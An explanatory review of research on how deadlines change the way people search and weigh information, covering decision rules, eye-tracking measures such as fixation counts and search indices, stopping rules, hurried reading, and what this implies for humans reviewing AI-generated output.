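# How time pressure changes the way people gather and weigh information: eye-tracking evidence and what it means for human review of machine output

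## Decision strategies, deadlines and what an eye tracker records

Time pressure is a deadline, or an instruction to hurry, that leaves people less time than they would otherwise take. Psychologists study its effect on decisions by asking people to choose among several options, limiting the time for some of the choices, and recording which information people look at before they answer. They want to know what people stop doing when time runs short. This also matters for the many people whose job is now to check machine output, since a hurried reviewer may miss the machine's mistakes.

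Software companies already face a version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling each engineer's output of code changes with the help of AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment held at about half. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. These figures don't establish what reviewers missed, because the company had also handed much of the reviewing to software, and a count of reversals leaves out defects that nobody has found. The study also measured reviewers' workload, not how long they spent reading. Laboratory experiments can show the effects of time pressure more directly, because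 the researcher sets the deadline and records the search.

### Decision rules and a worked example

The technical report *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986; journal version 1988) describes ten rules for choosing among options with several attributes, which are the features people compare. Three of these rules come up throughout the research on deadlines.

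A person who follows the weighted additive rule multiplies each attribute value by the importance of that attribute, sums the products for each option, and chooses the highest total. The rule is compensatory, meaning that strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. It is the standard example of analytical processing, which means examining and weighing all or most of the relevant information before deciding. Under the much shorter lexicographic rule, the person compares the options on the most important attribute and chooses the best one, going to the next attribute only if there is a tie. Satisficing, a concept from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough, so the person may never look at later options. Lexicographic choice and satisficing are both heuristics, decision rules that ignore part of the available information.

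In *The ticking time bomb*, Franco-Watkins, Davis and Johnson (2016) asked students to guess, under deadlines, which of three films earned the most at the box office. The students knew whether each film had a star, a large budget, a PG-13 rating and an original screenplay. Each attribute had a weight that showed how well it predicted success. A weight of .8 for the star meant that if only one of the three films had a star, there was an 80% chance that this film earned the most.

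| Film | Star (.8) | Large budget (.7) | PG-13 rating (.6) | Original screenplay (.5) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | .8 |
| B | no | no | yes | yes | 1.1 |
| C | no | yes | no | yes | 1.2 |

Someone who follows the lexicographic rule reads down the star column, sees that only A has a star, and picks A after reading three of the twelve cells. The weighted additive rule requires reading all twelve and leads to C, because C's budget and screenplay together outweigh A's star.

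Suppose a person wants to add up everything, working along the rows from the top, but a deadline stops them after six cells, which cover all of A's row and the first half of B's. A's total is .8 and B's is still zero, so they pick A. With time for two more cells, they would have picked B. A satisficer who accepts any film that has a star also picks A, after looking at one cell.

An observer who knows only that the person chose A therefore cannot tell whether they used a heuristic or ran out of time while analyzing the options. Showing the films in a different order would help a little, since someone interrupted while adding favors films near the top, but the pattern would take many choices to see. Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans (2022) point out in *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* that final choices and response times do not always show clearly which process produced them.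 This ambiguity is the main reason to record the search itself.

### Effort, accuracy and three responses to a deadline

Payne and colleagues did this without an eye tracker. In their account, a person knows several decision rules and selects among them by trading the effort that a rule costs against the accuracy that it brings. To measure effort, they broke each rule down into elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values, multiplying, adding or eliminating an option, and counted how many operations the rule needed to reach a choice. To measure accuracy, they compared the weighted total of the chosen option with two baselines:

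relative accuracy = (total of the chosen option − total of a random pick) / (highest available total − total of a random pick)

A random pick scores 0 on average and a completed weighted additive analysis scores 1. The weighted additive rule is correct by definition on this measure, so a heuristic can at best equal it when there is plenty of time.

The comparison changes once time is short. Payne and colleagues ran the ten rules on simulated problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes, and represented a deadline as a cap on the number of operations. If the weighted additive rule hit the cap, the program chose the best option so far. If the lexicographic or satisficing rule hit it, the program chose at random among the options not yet eliminated. These are the accuracy scores for problems in which the attributes differed widely in importance and some options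 could be plainly inferior to others:

| Rule | No limit | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 1.00 | .91 | .80 | .28 |
| Lexicographic | .90 | .90 | .90 | .59 |
| Satisficing | .31 | .32 | .34 | .23 |

With no limit on operations, the lexicographic rule gave up a tenth of the possible gain and needed about 60 operations on average, against 160 for the weighted additive rule. With a cap of 100 operations, the lexicographic rule was already more accurate, and with a cap of 50 it was twice as accurate. As the film example shows, the weighted additive rule works through one option at a time, so a cap can leave some options unexamined. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe pressure a quick look at every option is better than a thorough look at some of them. Satisficing also ignores information but scored poorly, so ignoring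 information is not enough by itself.

The advantage also depends on the problem. When the attributes were of similar importance, the unfinished weighted sum still beat the lexicographic rule at 100 operations, .80 to .69. At 50 operations, a rule that adds up the attribute values without weighting them did best for these problems, at .72. The tightest cap also interrupted heuristics, since the lexicographic rule needs about 170 operations for eight options with eight attributes. The simulation treats all operations as equally quick, which Payne and colleagues acknowledge is an oversimplification.

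To test whether people adapt in the same direction, the researchers used Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information behind a box. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so only one can be open at a time. The program logs which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long. Sixteen students chose among sets of four gambles. The gambles in a set had the same four outcome probabilities but different payoffs, from one cent to $9.99, so the probabilities served as attribute weights. The students had no time limit for half of their choices and 15 seconds for each of the others. In pilot tests without a time limit, people had taken about 50 seconds.

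Payne and colleagues found that the students responded to the deadline in three ways. They accelerated, cutting the average time per box from .67 to .49 seconds. They filtered, focusing on the more important information and skipping other information. They opened 16.7 boxes per choice instead of 35.0, and spent 40% of their looking time on the most likely outcome instead of 37%. They also changed strategy somewhat, shifting from reading each gamble through toward comparing all the gambles on one outcome.

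The evidence for this last response is weaker than for the other two. Payne and colleagues used an index that runs from −1, when every move goes between options on the same attribute, to +1, when every move stays within one option. The average went from −.22 to −.28 under the deadline, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Making the outcome probabilities more unequal shifted the same students' average far more, from −.12 to −.37. The students also spread their time across attributes significantly less evenly when they had to hurry, which gives the claim more support.

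In the first half of the session, the deadline cut the students' relative accuracy from .63 to .33. In the second half, they did as well with the deadline (.63) as without it (.61), although they still opened only about half as many boxes. With some practice, then, they could skip much of the information without a measurable loss of accuracy, at least in problems where a few numbers accounted for most of the value.

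Payne and colleagues then gave ten other students 25 seconds instead of 15. These students also opened fewer boxes and spent less time on each. Their focus on the most likely outcome increased only marginally, and the pattern of their moves did not change. Based on both experiments, the researchers proposed that people respond to deadlines in a fixed order, first speeding up, then filtering, and changing strategy only when the first two responses are no longer enough.

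That order remains a hypothesis. It rests on a comparison between two small groups, and no student in either experiment faced a deadline that tightened step by step. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) describe an earlier experiment in which people who accelerated more tended to filter less. This would fit better with each person leaning on one response or the other than with everyone going through the same sequence. Maule and Summers also add ignoring the deadline and falling back on habit to the list of responses.

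People also don't always balance effort and accuracy well. In the follow-up study *When time is money*, where delay itself was costly, participants generally adapted, but their expected payoff was lower when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed to save effort.

### What an eye tracker records

Mouselab records only the boxes a person deliberately opens. Payne and colleagues argued that the mouse slows people down very little, since moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second. But the eyes are quicker, making three to six larger movements per second in tasks such as reading or choosing, according to Wedel and colleagues. At that rate, a person could take 45 to 90 looks in fifteen seconds, many of them repeats, while the hurried students opened about 17 boxes.

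Most eye trackers in this research shine infrared light at the eyes and use a camera to record its reflections from the cornea, the front surface of the eye. After a short calibration, software converts the reflections into a position on the screen, typically 50 or 60 times per second and to within about half a degree of visual angle. Other software then sorts these positions into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause on one spot, usually for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, during which the person takes in detail. A saccade is the jump to the next spot. It lasts 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, during which the visual system suppresses perception.

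People have to move their eyes because sharp vision covers only about one percent of the visual field at a time. This region is about two degrees wide, or roughly two centimeters on a screen at a normal viewing distance. Researchers divide the display into regions of interest, such as one for each cell of the film table. They then count the fixations in each region, add up their durations and note the order in which the eyes moved between regions. In the film example, both people choose A, but the one who follows the lexicographic rule would leave three fixations down the star column, while the interrupted adder would leave four along the top row and two in the row below. Real recordings are messier, with repeated looks, blinks and lost data. Wedel and colleagues mention a rule of thumb for discarding a participant when the software can classify less than 80% of the samples as fixations.

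Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, tracked the eyes of 39 people who had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. Between the longest and the shortest limit, reading speed rose by only about a sixth, from 166 to 192 words per minute, but readers skipped 39% of the words instead of 31%, and their rate of going back to words they had already passed fell from .59 to .32. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 83% to 59%. Going back is one way to check a statement against an earlier one, so a reviewer who goes back less often may miss a contradiction. That is an inference, since Bai and colleagues tested comprehension and did not plant errors in the texts.

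Gaze can also differ from attention. Wedel and colleagues regard eye movements as a valid indicator of attention in most natural decision tasks, but inferring a person's goals or other higher mental states tends to require more experimental control and further assumptions. Franco-Watkins and colleagues distinguish overt attention, which goes to the information a person is currently taking in, from covert attention, which keeps earlier information in mind. Someone whose eyes rest on film B's budget may still be thinking about film A's star. Similarly, a reviewer whose eyes never land on a faulty line is unlikely to catch the fault, but a fixation on the line does not prove that the reviewer noticed it.

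Many researchers interpret the effects of deadlines through a dual-process account, in which fast, automatic processing comes first and slower, deliberate processing may correct it. On this view, a deadline prevents the correction, so the first response stands. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review, describes time pressure and stress as factors that can be crucial to how far people rely on intuition or analysis. Other researchers dispute that the evidence calls for two kinds of processing. Decision speed alone cannot settle this dispute, and *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), a study of how people share with others, warns against treating decision time as a direct indicator of intuition or deliberation. A person who picks film A after two seconds may have followed a hunch or may have started a calculation that the deadline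 cut short.

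## How researchers infer a decision strategy from eye movements

An eye tracker records where a person looked and for how long, and the researcher has to infer the decision rule from that. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, point out that a recording captures some things almost directly, such as the length of a saccade. Attention and decision strategy can't be recorded this directly, so the researcher has to choose something observable to stand in for each. Orquin and Holmqvist (2018), in *Threats to the validity of eye-movement research in psychology*, describe nine such threats and argue that awareness of method has not kept up with the spread of cheap, easy-to-use equipment. Studies of deadlines rely mostly on five measures, and each can change for reasons other than a change of strategy.

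### Number of fixations and share of information seen

Researchers usually treat the number of fixations per decision as a measure of the amount of processing. The count combines how many different cells a person looks at with how often they return to cells they have already seen. In the film example, someone adding up values makes six fixations on six cells before the deadline, but someone looking back and forth between two films' budgets could make six fixations on only two cells.

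Many studies therefore also report the share of information seen, which is the percentage of displayed cells that a person fixated at least once. In the film table, the share is 100% for a completed weighted additive analysis and 25% for the lexicographic rule. A low share is often the first evidence that people ignored information, but an interruption also lowers it. For example, the person who ran out of time while adding saw only half the table.

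Both measures depend on the software that groups raw samples into fixations. If its settings merge two neighboring pauses into one, the count falls and the average duration rises, even though the eyes moved in the same way. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues warn that studies are hard to compare unless they report these settings. The problem is smaller within one experiment, where the same settings apply with and without a deadline.

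Calculating the share of information seen also requires assuming that people see what they fixate and miss what they don't. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that an eye tracker shows where people looked but not what they saw. In visual search experiments, people sometimes fixate the object they are looking for, continue searching, and come back to it later. People can also recognize things they never fixate. How far from the fixation point they can do this depends on the object's size and on crowding, the difficulty of recognizing something that has other things close around it. For example, a price may be readable at some distance from the fixation point when it is alone on the screen but not when it is in a dense table.

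The results also depend on how the researcher draws the regions of interest. A tight region around a cell misses fixations that land just beside it, and a large one picks up fixations meant for its neighbor. Hooge and colleagues consider this a minor issue in sparse displays, where most fixations fall on the few objects present. They also find that many papers don't describe their regions well enough for others to repeat the analysis.

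### Mean fixation duration

Researchers often interpret long fixations as a sign of deliberation and short ones as a sign of intuition or heuristics. For example, Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2024) interpret shorter fixations under a deadline partly in this way in *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios*. There is some basis for this interpretation, since mental arithmetic does affect fixation durations. In *How distinct are intuition and deliberation?*, Horstmann, Ahlgrimm and Glöckner (2009) asked ten people to judge which of two cities was larger by calculating weighted sums from three attributes. Their fixations lasted 386 milliseconds on average, and 18.5% lasted more than half a second.

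Horstmann and colleagues then tested whether ordinary deliberation produces the same pattern of eye movements. Twenty students at the University of Bonn judged pairs of unnamed German cities from plus and minus signs, which showed whether each city had, for instance, an airport or a first-league soccer team. Half of the pairs came with three attributes and half with twelve. The researchers asked ten students to decide fast and follow their gut feeling, and the other ten to balance reasons before deciding. All twenty also used twelve pieces of evidence to judge which of two suspects was more likely to have committed a murder. Nobody had a deadline, but the instruction to decide fast was itself a form of time pressure.

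| Average per decision | Cities, 3 attributes: intuitive / deliberate | Cities, 12 attributes: intuitive / deliberate | Suspects, 12 attributes: intuitive / deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time (seconds) | 5.0 / 6.8 | 12.8 / 17.6 | 8.6 / 13.1 |
| Mean fixation duration (milliseconds) | 168 / 168 | 177 / 181 | 181 / 186 |
| Number of fixations | 10 / 16 | 34 / 51 | 21 / 31 |
| Share of information seen | 79% / 87% | 68% / 76% | 49% / 58% |
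| Returns to cells already seen | 4.5 / 8.5 | 13.3 / 25.6 | 6.5 / 12.6 |

The deliberate group took longer than the intuitive group, looked at more cells and returned to them about twice as often. Fixation lengths differed between the groups by only a few milliseconds, which was well within chance, and in both groups only about 2% of fixations lasted half a second or more. The shares of cells looked at may be slightly too low, since each cell in the twelve-attribute displays was about 1.6 degrees high and a student could have read a sign in the next row without fixating it.

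With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The students might also have misunderstood or ignored their instructions. Horstmann and colleagues ran a second study to see whether the results would hold when the same people followed both instructions, and whether the effects were stable over time. Six other students judged suspects on three days of one week and switched instructions each time. Three of them averaged 21 fixations per decision when deliberating, 8 when deciding intuitively and 18 when deliberating again. Their mean fixation durations were 206, 192 and 204 milliseconds, respectively. The other three showed a similar small difference in duration. This difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a real effect in so small a sample. Even if it is real, it is much smaller than the change in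 the number of fixations.

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that intuition and deliberation share the same basic process, with deliberation adding more searching and checking. No dual-process theory predicted how a sharper separation would appear in eye movements, so they assumed it would look like the serial calculation in their preliminary study. Their results count against that picture of deliberation more than against dual-process accounts in general. It is also possible that an instruction to balance reasons encourages only one kind of deliberation, or doesn't change people's thinking much.

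If fixations do not lengthen when people deliberate, shorter fixations under a deadline are weak evidence that people have stopped deliberating. They may only reflect acceleration, in which people take the same steps faster. Fixation duration also depends on things other than time pressure. Hooge and colleagues note that low contrast, clutter and material that is hard to understand all lengthen fixations. In the Bonn experiment, going from three attributes to twelve reliably lengthened them by around ten milliseconds. Practice shortens fixations, according to Wedel and colleagues, so an experimenter who always puts the hurried choices last could mistake practice for an effect of the deadline.

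### First fixation

The first fixation seems to be a clearer clue, since it comes before most of the weighing. Researchers often take it to show what a person prioritizes. For example, someone who follows the lexicographic rule should look first at the most important attribute.

But the first fixation commonly lands near the center of the screen, where every other location is easy to reach. Wedel and colleagues add that bright or colorful objects attract early looks, and that rows of text or products encourage people to start at the top left. In the film table, the star column is the most important attribute and also the leftmost, so a first look at film A's star could reflect importance or reading habit. Changing the position of the attributes from trial to trial would separate the two explanations. Many researchers also fix the starting point. Horstmann and colleagues showed a cross in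 the middle of the screen before each decision and left the first fixation out of their analysis.

Some studies measure how long people take to first look at a region, but it is not obvious how to count people who never look at it. In an example from Hooge and colleagues, 22 of 50 viewers look at one part of an advertisement, after 1.33 seconds on average, and 12 look at another part, after 0.7 seconds. These figures leave it unclear which part attracts attention better. One solution is to report the time by which half of all viewers have looked at a region, or a smaller fraction if fewer than half ever do.

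Deadlines make this problem worse. When a trial ends after three seconds, any first look that would have come later is missing from the data. The average time to a first look falls, even if people go through the display in the same order and at the same speed as they would without a deadline.

### Direction of search

The direction of search comes closest to describing a rule. If a is the number of option-wise moves, from one attribute to another within the same option, and d is the number of attribute-wise moves, from one option to another on the same attribute, then:

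search index = (a − d) / (a + d)

Payne and colleagues used this index, which runs from −1 to +1, in their Mouselab experiments. In the film example, the person who reads down the star column makes two attribute-wise moves and scores −1. The person who reads A's row and half of B's makes four option-wise moves and scores +1, since the diagonal jump to the next row does not count.

Real scores fall in between, and they depend partly on the shape of the table. Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, examined how the index behaves when people look around at random, and found that it can lead to wrong conclusions about their strategy. A table with more attributes than options offers more option-wise moves than attribute-wise ones. From any cell in the film table, three other cells belong to the same film and two to the same attribute, so random looking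 would give an index of about +.2. With two cities and twelve attributes, as in the Bonn experiment, it would give about +.83.

Their alternative, the Search Measure, corrects for this. For A options, D attributes and N moves of any kind:

Search Measure = √N · [(AD/N)(a − d) − (D − A)] / √[A²(D − 1) + D²(A − 1)]

The formula follows from a simple model of random search in which every move is equally likely to land on any of the A × D cells, including the one the person is already looking at. The chance of an option-wise move is then (D − 1)/(AD) and that of an attribute-wise move is (A − 1)/(AD), so after N moves a − d would average N(D − A)/(AD). Multiplying that average by AD/N gives D − A, which the formula subtracts so that random search scores 0 on average. The square roots convert the remainder into standard deviations, which measure how much random searches differ from one another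 by chance. A score of −2 means that the search was two standard deviations more attribute-wise than the average random search.

With two options and two attributes, D − A is zero and the formula shrinks to √2 · (a − d)/√N. Some examples show how it behaves:

| Moves (N) | Option-wise (a) | Attribute-wise (d) | Search index | Search Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 6 | −.5 | −1.9 |
| 36 | 8 | 24 | −.5 | −3.8 |
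| 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −2.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | −.5 | −2.8 |

In the first two examples, people mix their moves in the same proportions, but the longer search gets a score twice as far from zero. This suits a test of randomness, since a lopsided pattern is less likely to be a coincidence the longer it continues, but it makes the score a poor measure of how attribute-wise a search was. The last two examples show the reverse problem, where a purely attribute-wise search and a mixed one get the same score. Perkovic, Bown and Kaptan (2018), in *Systematicity of Search Index*, trace both objections to a 1994 reply by Payne and Bettman.

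A deadline shortens the search, which can change the Search Measure even when the mix of moves stays the same. For example, cutting 36 moves to 9 would raise a score of −3.8 to −1.9, as if people had become less attribute-wise. For people who search mainly option-wise, the same cut would lower a positive score, which could be mistaken for a shift toward comparing attributes, but shortening alone cannot make the score negative. The simple index does not depend on length when the mix stays the same, but it becomes erratic when people make very few moves, and with only one countable move it has to be −1 or +1.

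Inferring a strategy also depends on when in a trial the eye movements occur. Wedel and colleagues describe early evidence that people first compare options on single attributes and later look through individual options. A deadline that cut off only the later part would make the average search more attribute-wise, even though nobody had changed their method. In more recent recordings, however, people alternate several times between comparing two or three products on one attribute and looking at two or three attributes of one product.

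Someone who alternates like this may score close to zero, as would someone who looks around at random. To tell them apart, Perkovic and colleagues propose an index that counts runs of several option-wise or attribute-wise moves in a row. It gives longer runs more weight, discounts those that a simulation shows to be likely by chance, and divides by the length of the whole search. The result ranges from 0 for random search to 1 for fully systematic search. They tested the index on 32 people who chose the healthiest of four options, with the information either grouped or scrambled, and concluded that it was valid. The index measures how orderly a search was, but it doesn't identify the decision rule, because many different rules can involve an orderly search.

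### Comparing attributes can be analytical

A person can follow a compensatory rule while comparing options one attribute at a time. It is therefore unsafe to treat option-wise search as a sign of a compensatory rule and attribute-wise search as a sign of a heuristic, as researchers often do. Suppose a person compares films A and C in the film table one attribute at a time. A leads by .8 for its star, C leads by .7 for its budget and .5 for its screenplay, and neither gains anything from the rating. C wins by .4, the same as the difference between the weighted totals of 1.2 and .8.

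A person can add up each film's scores and subtract the totals, or subtract the scores on each attribute and add up the differences, and get the same result. Both procedures are compensatory and use all the information, but the second produces attribute-wise eye movements. Conversely, a satisficer who examines one option at a time uses a heuristic but produces option-wise eye movements.

The Bonn experiment is evidence that the usual link can fail in practice. With twelve attributes per city, the Search Measure was −1.38 in the intuitive group and −2.88 in the deliberate group, so the students who were trying to balance reasons searched more attribute-wise. Their longer search explains only a small part of the difference. With the same mix of moves, 50% more fixations would have changed the score from −1.38 to roughly −1.7.

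Horstmann and colleagues suggest that layout may be responsible. The attributes of the cities appeared in an arbitrary order, so reading across a row saved students from checking its label again. The evidence about the suspects appeared in order of importance, and both groups' scores were close to zero (.38 and −.18).

The researchers also compared the students' choices with the predictions of several rules. In the suspect task, which they had designed so that the rules would often predict different choices, the weighted additive rule fitted best for seven of the ten intuitive students and eight of the ten deliberate ones. It was also the most common fit for cities with three attributes. For cities with twelve attributes, the choices of nine of the twenty students fitted no single rule, so that part of the experiment provides little evidence about strategy.

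The fit can be good even if the students did not multiply and add. Their fixations were much shorter than those of people who were asked to calculate, and Horstmann and colleagues suspect that an automatic process produces similar answers. If they are right, people can weigh most of the information without their eye movements showing signs of calculation.

### Free viewing, hidden cells and mouse tracking

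The way an experiment reveals information also affects how people search. In free viewing, all the cells are visible from the start, so people can compare them quickly and naturally. But they can also pick up information through peripheral vision, which isn't counted in the measured share of information seen.

A display linked to an eye tracker can reveal each cell only while the person is looking at it. This removes most of the uncertainty about peripheral vision, because a cell that never opened cannot have influenced the choice. It also removes the overview that normally helps people decide where to look next, and may make them rely more on position and memory. The first fixation in such a display reveals little about which content attracts attention, because all the content is still hidden.

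Mouse tracking also hides the cells until people open them with the mouse. This slows people down and tends to make them search more systematically. Horstmann and colleagues argue that this can interfere with intuition, which may depend on quick comparisons. Because of the delay, a deadline that leaves enough time in free viewing may also make people skip information when they use a mouse.

Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, compared Mouselab with eye tracking for choices among mobile phones. They found only minor differences between the two methods in how people searched and how they later described their strategies. Participants were making shopping decisions using attributes they had picked beforehand, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar displays and short deadlines.

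Neither method records how people combine what they have seen. To find out, Reisen and colleagues interviewed participants afterward and helped them turn their strategy into exact instructions for choosing a phone. One participant's instructions were to eliminate every phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert, then select the cheapest. Another's were to count how many of nine features each phone had.

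Such instructions reproduced 73% of people's choices in the first experiment and 67% in the second, compared with 25% expected from picking one of the four phones at random. This is good evidence that people can describe something close to their strategy. But participants in the first experiment worked out their rules after making the choices, with screenshots of five of those choices as reminders, and earned money for each match. This gave them a reason to find rules that fitted their choices, even if they had not followed those rules at the time.

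## Looking at less and stopping sooner

The time a person spends looking is roughly the number of fixations multiplied by their average length. People facing a deadline can therefore shorten a search by making shorter fixations or fewer of them. They make fewer by skipping things as they go or by stopping early. Skipping lets them choose what to leave out, but if they stop early they miss whatever they would have looked at last.

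In the Mouselab results of Payne and colleagues, multiplying the number of boxes opened by the average time per box gives about 23 seconds of looking without a limit and about 8 seconds with the 15-second limit. If the students had opened their usual 35 boxes at the faster pace, they would have needed 17 seconds, more than the deadline allowed. So faster looking accounts for about 6 of the 15 seconds saved, and opening fewer boxes accounts for the other 9.

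Eye movements show a similar drop. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), 26 people each chose between a certain and a risky option, both with a one-second limit and with no limit. The time limit reduced the average number of fixations per choice from 9.8 to 5.0. Fixations on the risky option fell more, from 5.7 to 2.3, than fixations on the certain option, which fell from 4.1 to 2.7. A risky option usually takes more reading because it involves probabilities as well as amounts, so people may not have had time to finish reading it.

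### Filtering when choosing among brands

Pieters and Warlop (1998), in *Visual Attention During Brand Choice* (journal version 1999), studied the eye movements of consumers choosing among packaged brands and found all three responses to time pressure that Payne and colleagues had described. Consumers scanned faster, filtered the information and changed the pattern of their scanning.

Hurried consumers skipped more of the ingredient text but less of the pictures. Highly motivated consumers skipped more of the pictures and less of the brand information, so time pressure and low motivation both shifted attention toward pictures. One likely reason is that people can take in most of a picture in a look or two, while they have to read a list of ingredients.

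A shorter average fixation doesn't necessarily mean that people are speeding up. If people fixate on text and pictures for different lengths of time, the average also changes when they look at a different mix of the two. To show that people speed up, a researcher has to compare fixations on the same kind of material.

Filtering can do harm because people drop information that matters to them as well as information that doesn't. *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by van Herpen and van Trijp in which people had to choose a breakfast cereal based on its nutrition label. Under high time pressure, they were less likely to look at the labels and spent less time on them, although the task depended on them.

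Pieters and Warlop also compared the brands people chose with the ones they rejected. The chosen brand received longer fixations, more eye movements between its own parts and more eye movements to and from other brands. This was true with and without time pressure, even though people in a hurry looked at less.

### Three rules for stopping

A person who stops early needs a way to decide they have seen enough. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tested three possible rules. The researchers showed 41 students 75 sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks and gave them three seconds to choose from each set. The students also rated the snacks separately, so the researchers knew how much each student liked each one.

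The three rules differ in what makes a person stop:

| Rule | Chance of stopping while time and unseen snacks remain | Snack chosen |
|---|---|---|
| See everything possible | Zero | The best one seen |
| Stop at good enough | Certain once a snack meets the person's standard, zero before that | The snack that met the standard, or the best one seen if time runs out |
| Hybrid | Rises with the time elapsed and with the value of the best snack seen so far | The best one seen |

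The first rule is the best policy if looking has no downside. The second is satisficing. Under the hybrid rule, a person may stop at any point, but is more likely to stop after seeing a good snack and as more time passes.

Suppose a student looks at pretzels, chocolate, crackers and cookies in that order, and would rate them 3, 7, 2 and 8 out of 10. A student who tries to see everything looks at all four and takes the cookies, if the three seconds last that long. A satisficer with a standard of 6 stops at the chocolate and never sees the cookies. A student who follows the hybrid rule will probably look past the pretzels, and might then stop at the chocolate or go on to the crackers and return to the chocolate. Neither of the other rules would produce that last sequence while time remained.

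These search rules differ in what should make people stop. If people try to see everything possible, finding a good snack early should not shorten the search. If they satisfice with a fixed standard, they should stop as soon as they find a snack that meets it, and elapsed time should make no difference until the limit. Reutskaja and colleagues found that students were more likely to stop both when the best snack they had seen so far was a good one and when more time had passed, as the hybrid rule predicts.

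The hybrid rule describes this behavior but doesn't establish its cause. A satisficer whose standard drops as the deadline approaches would also become more likely to stop over time, and would sometimes return to a snack that had not been good enough earlier. Differences between students could add to the effect, because if their standards vary, the average chance of stopping rises gradually with value even if each student has a sharp cutoff. The small sets are also less informative about stopping than the larger ones, because three seconds was more than the students needed for four snacks.

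Students chose well among the snacks they saw, but which snacks they saw had little to do with how much they liked them. Their first looks favored better snacks by only about 7 to 10%, and position on the screen had a clearer influence. This matters most in large sets. At three to six eye movements per second, three seconds allow 9 to 18 looks, some of which go to snacks already seen, so few people can cover all sixteen. If someone sees eight of the sixteen and the selection is unrelated to value, there is a 50% chance that they never look at their favorite, however carefully they compare the eight they see.

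Every set in the experiment had the three-second limit, so the results describe how people search in a hurry but can't show how a deadline changes the search. Given a minute per choice, the same students might have used a similar stopping rule, but with higher standards or more patience.

### Reading with too little time

People checking a text or an image aim to take in everything that matters or to find one particular thing. Reading is closer to that task than choosing a snack is. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, people skipped more words and went back less often when they had 30 seconds for a text than when they had 90. These results are averages for 32 of the 39 readers, as the researchers excluded seven for poor tracking or outlying measurements.

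A skipped word is one that the eyes pass over without a fixation. Readers skip words all the time, especially short, common and predictable ones, which they can often recognize without looking at them directly. Under the tightest limit, readers skipped only about one more word in every twelve. At the measured speeds, readers could get through about 96 words in 30 seconds and about 249 in 90 seconds. Much of the loss in comprehension therefore probably came from passages that hurried readers never reached or never went back to.

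Bai and colleagues had the readers do 20 seconds of mental arithmetic, which made it harder to rehearse the text, and then tested what they had understood. The readers first recalled the text freely and then answered five multiple-choice questions. The shortest time limit reduced accuracy on the questions by 24 percentage points but lowered the recall score only from .52 to .44. The two scores are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people who read in a hurry keep the gist and lose details. One hurried reader of a text about a city's bicycle program remembered free helmets and the aim of reducing traffic congestion, but nothing more specific.

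A French study by Vibert, Colas and Danion (2025), which Bai and colleagues used as an independent check, had similar results. Readers with less time made shorter fixations and longer jumps. They also looked directly at a smaller share of the content words, which carry most of the meaning, so skipping under time pressure is not limited to words like "the" and "of".

Bai and colleagues also built a simulated reader to find out why people adapt like this. The program earns points for comprehension and loses some for each eye movement, and it learns by trial and error when to move on, skip or go back. Under a time limit, it skipped more and went back less, as people do. A version with unlimited memory went back less often and reached far higher comprehension than people do, which suggests that readers go back partly to make up for what they have forgotten or failed to connect. But the researchers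 also gave the time-limited version a bonus for progress through the text and a penalty for ending a sentence early, so its tendency to get through the text at the expense of understanding each part comes partly from how they set the rewards.

### Searching for a target under a deadline

Visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, is simpler than reading, and failures are easier to count. Cambronero-Delgadillo and colleagues asked 24 people to find a tilted letter T among fourteen tilted Ls and report which way it leaned, then do the same in a second display. Each correct answer earned a point. With no time limit, people took 6.1 seconds on average for both displays and almost never gave a wrong answer. The researchers then limited the total time for the two searches. The mildest limit was each person's own average, and the tightest was one standard deviation below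 it.

Accuracy in the first search stayed above 90% under the mild and medium time limits and above 80% under the tightest one. In the second search, accuracy was only about 67% under the mild limit and fell to 28% under the tightest. People could press a button to abandon the first display and move on to the second, which was worth just as much, but they did so in only 1 to 2% of trials.

Cambronero-Delgadillo and colleagues interpret this as people giving priority to the first target. They also cautiously suggest that finding one target may briefly impair the search for the next. The time limit alone may explain much of the pattern. Someone who works through the displays in order at their usual pace will run out of time during the second one, and under the mild limit this would happen in up to about half of the trials. The actual failure rate was about a third, so people gained some time,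 whether from hurrying or from practice. Someone who checks a stack of documents in the same way would give the least attention to those at the bottom.

The deadline did not shorten people's fixations in this experiment. A T among Ls takes about as long to identify as an L does, and people may already have been spending the minimum time needed on each letter. If so, people can shorten their fixations only so far, and in a task where they are already near that limit, they can save time only by skipping items or stopping sooner.

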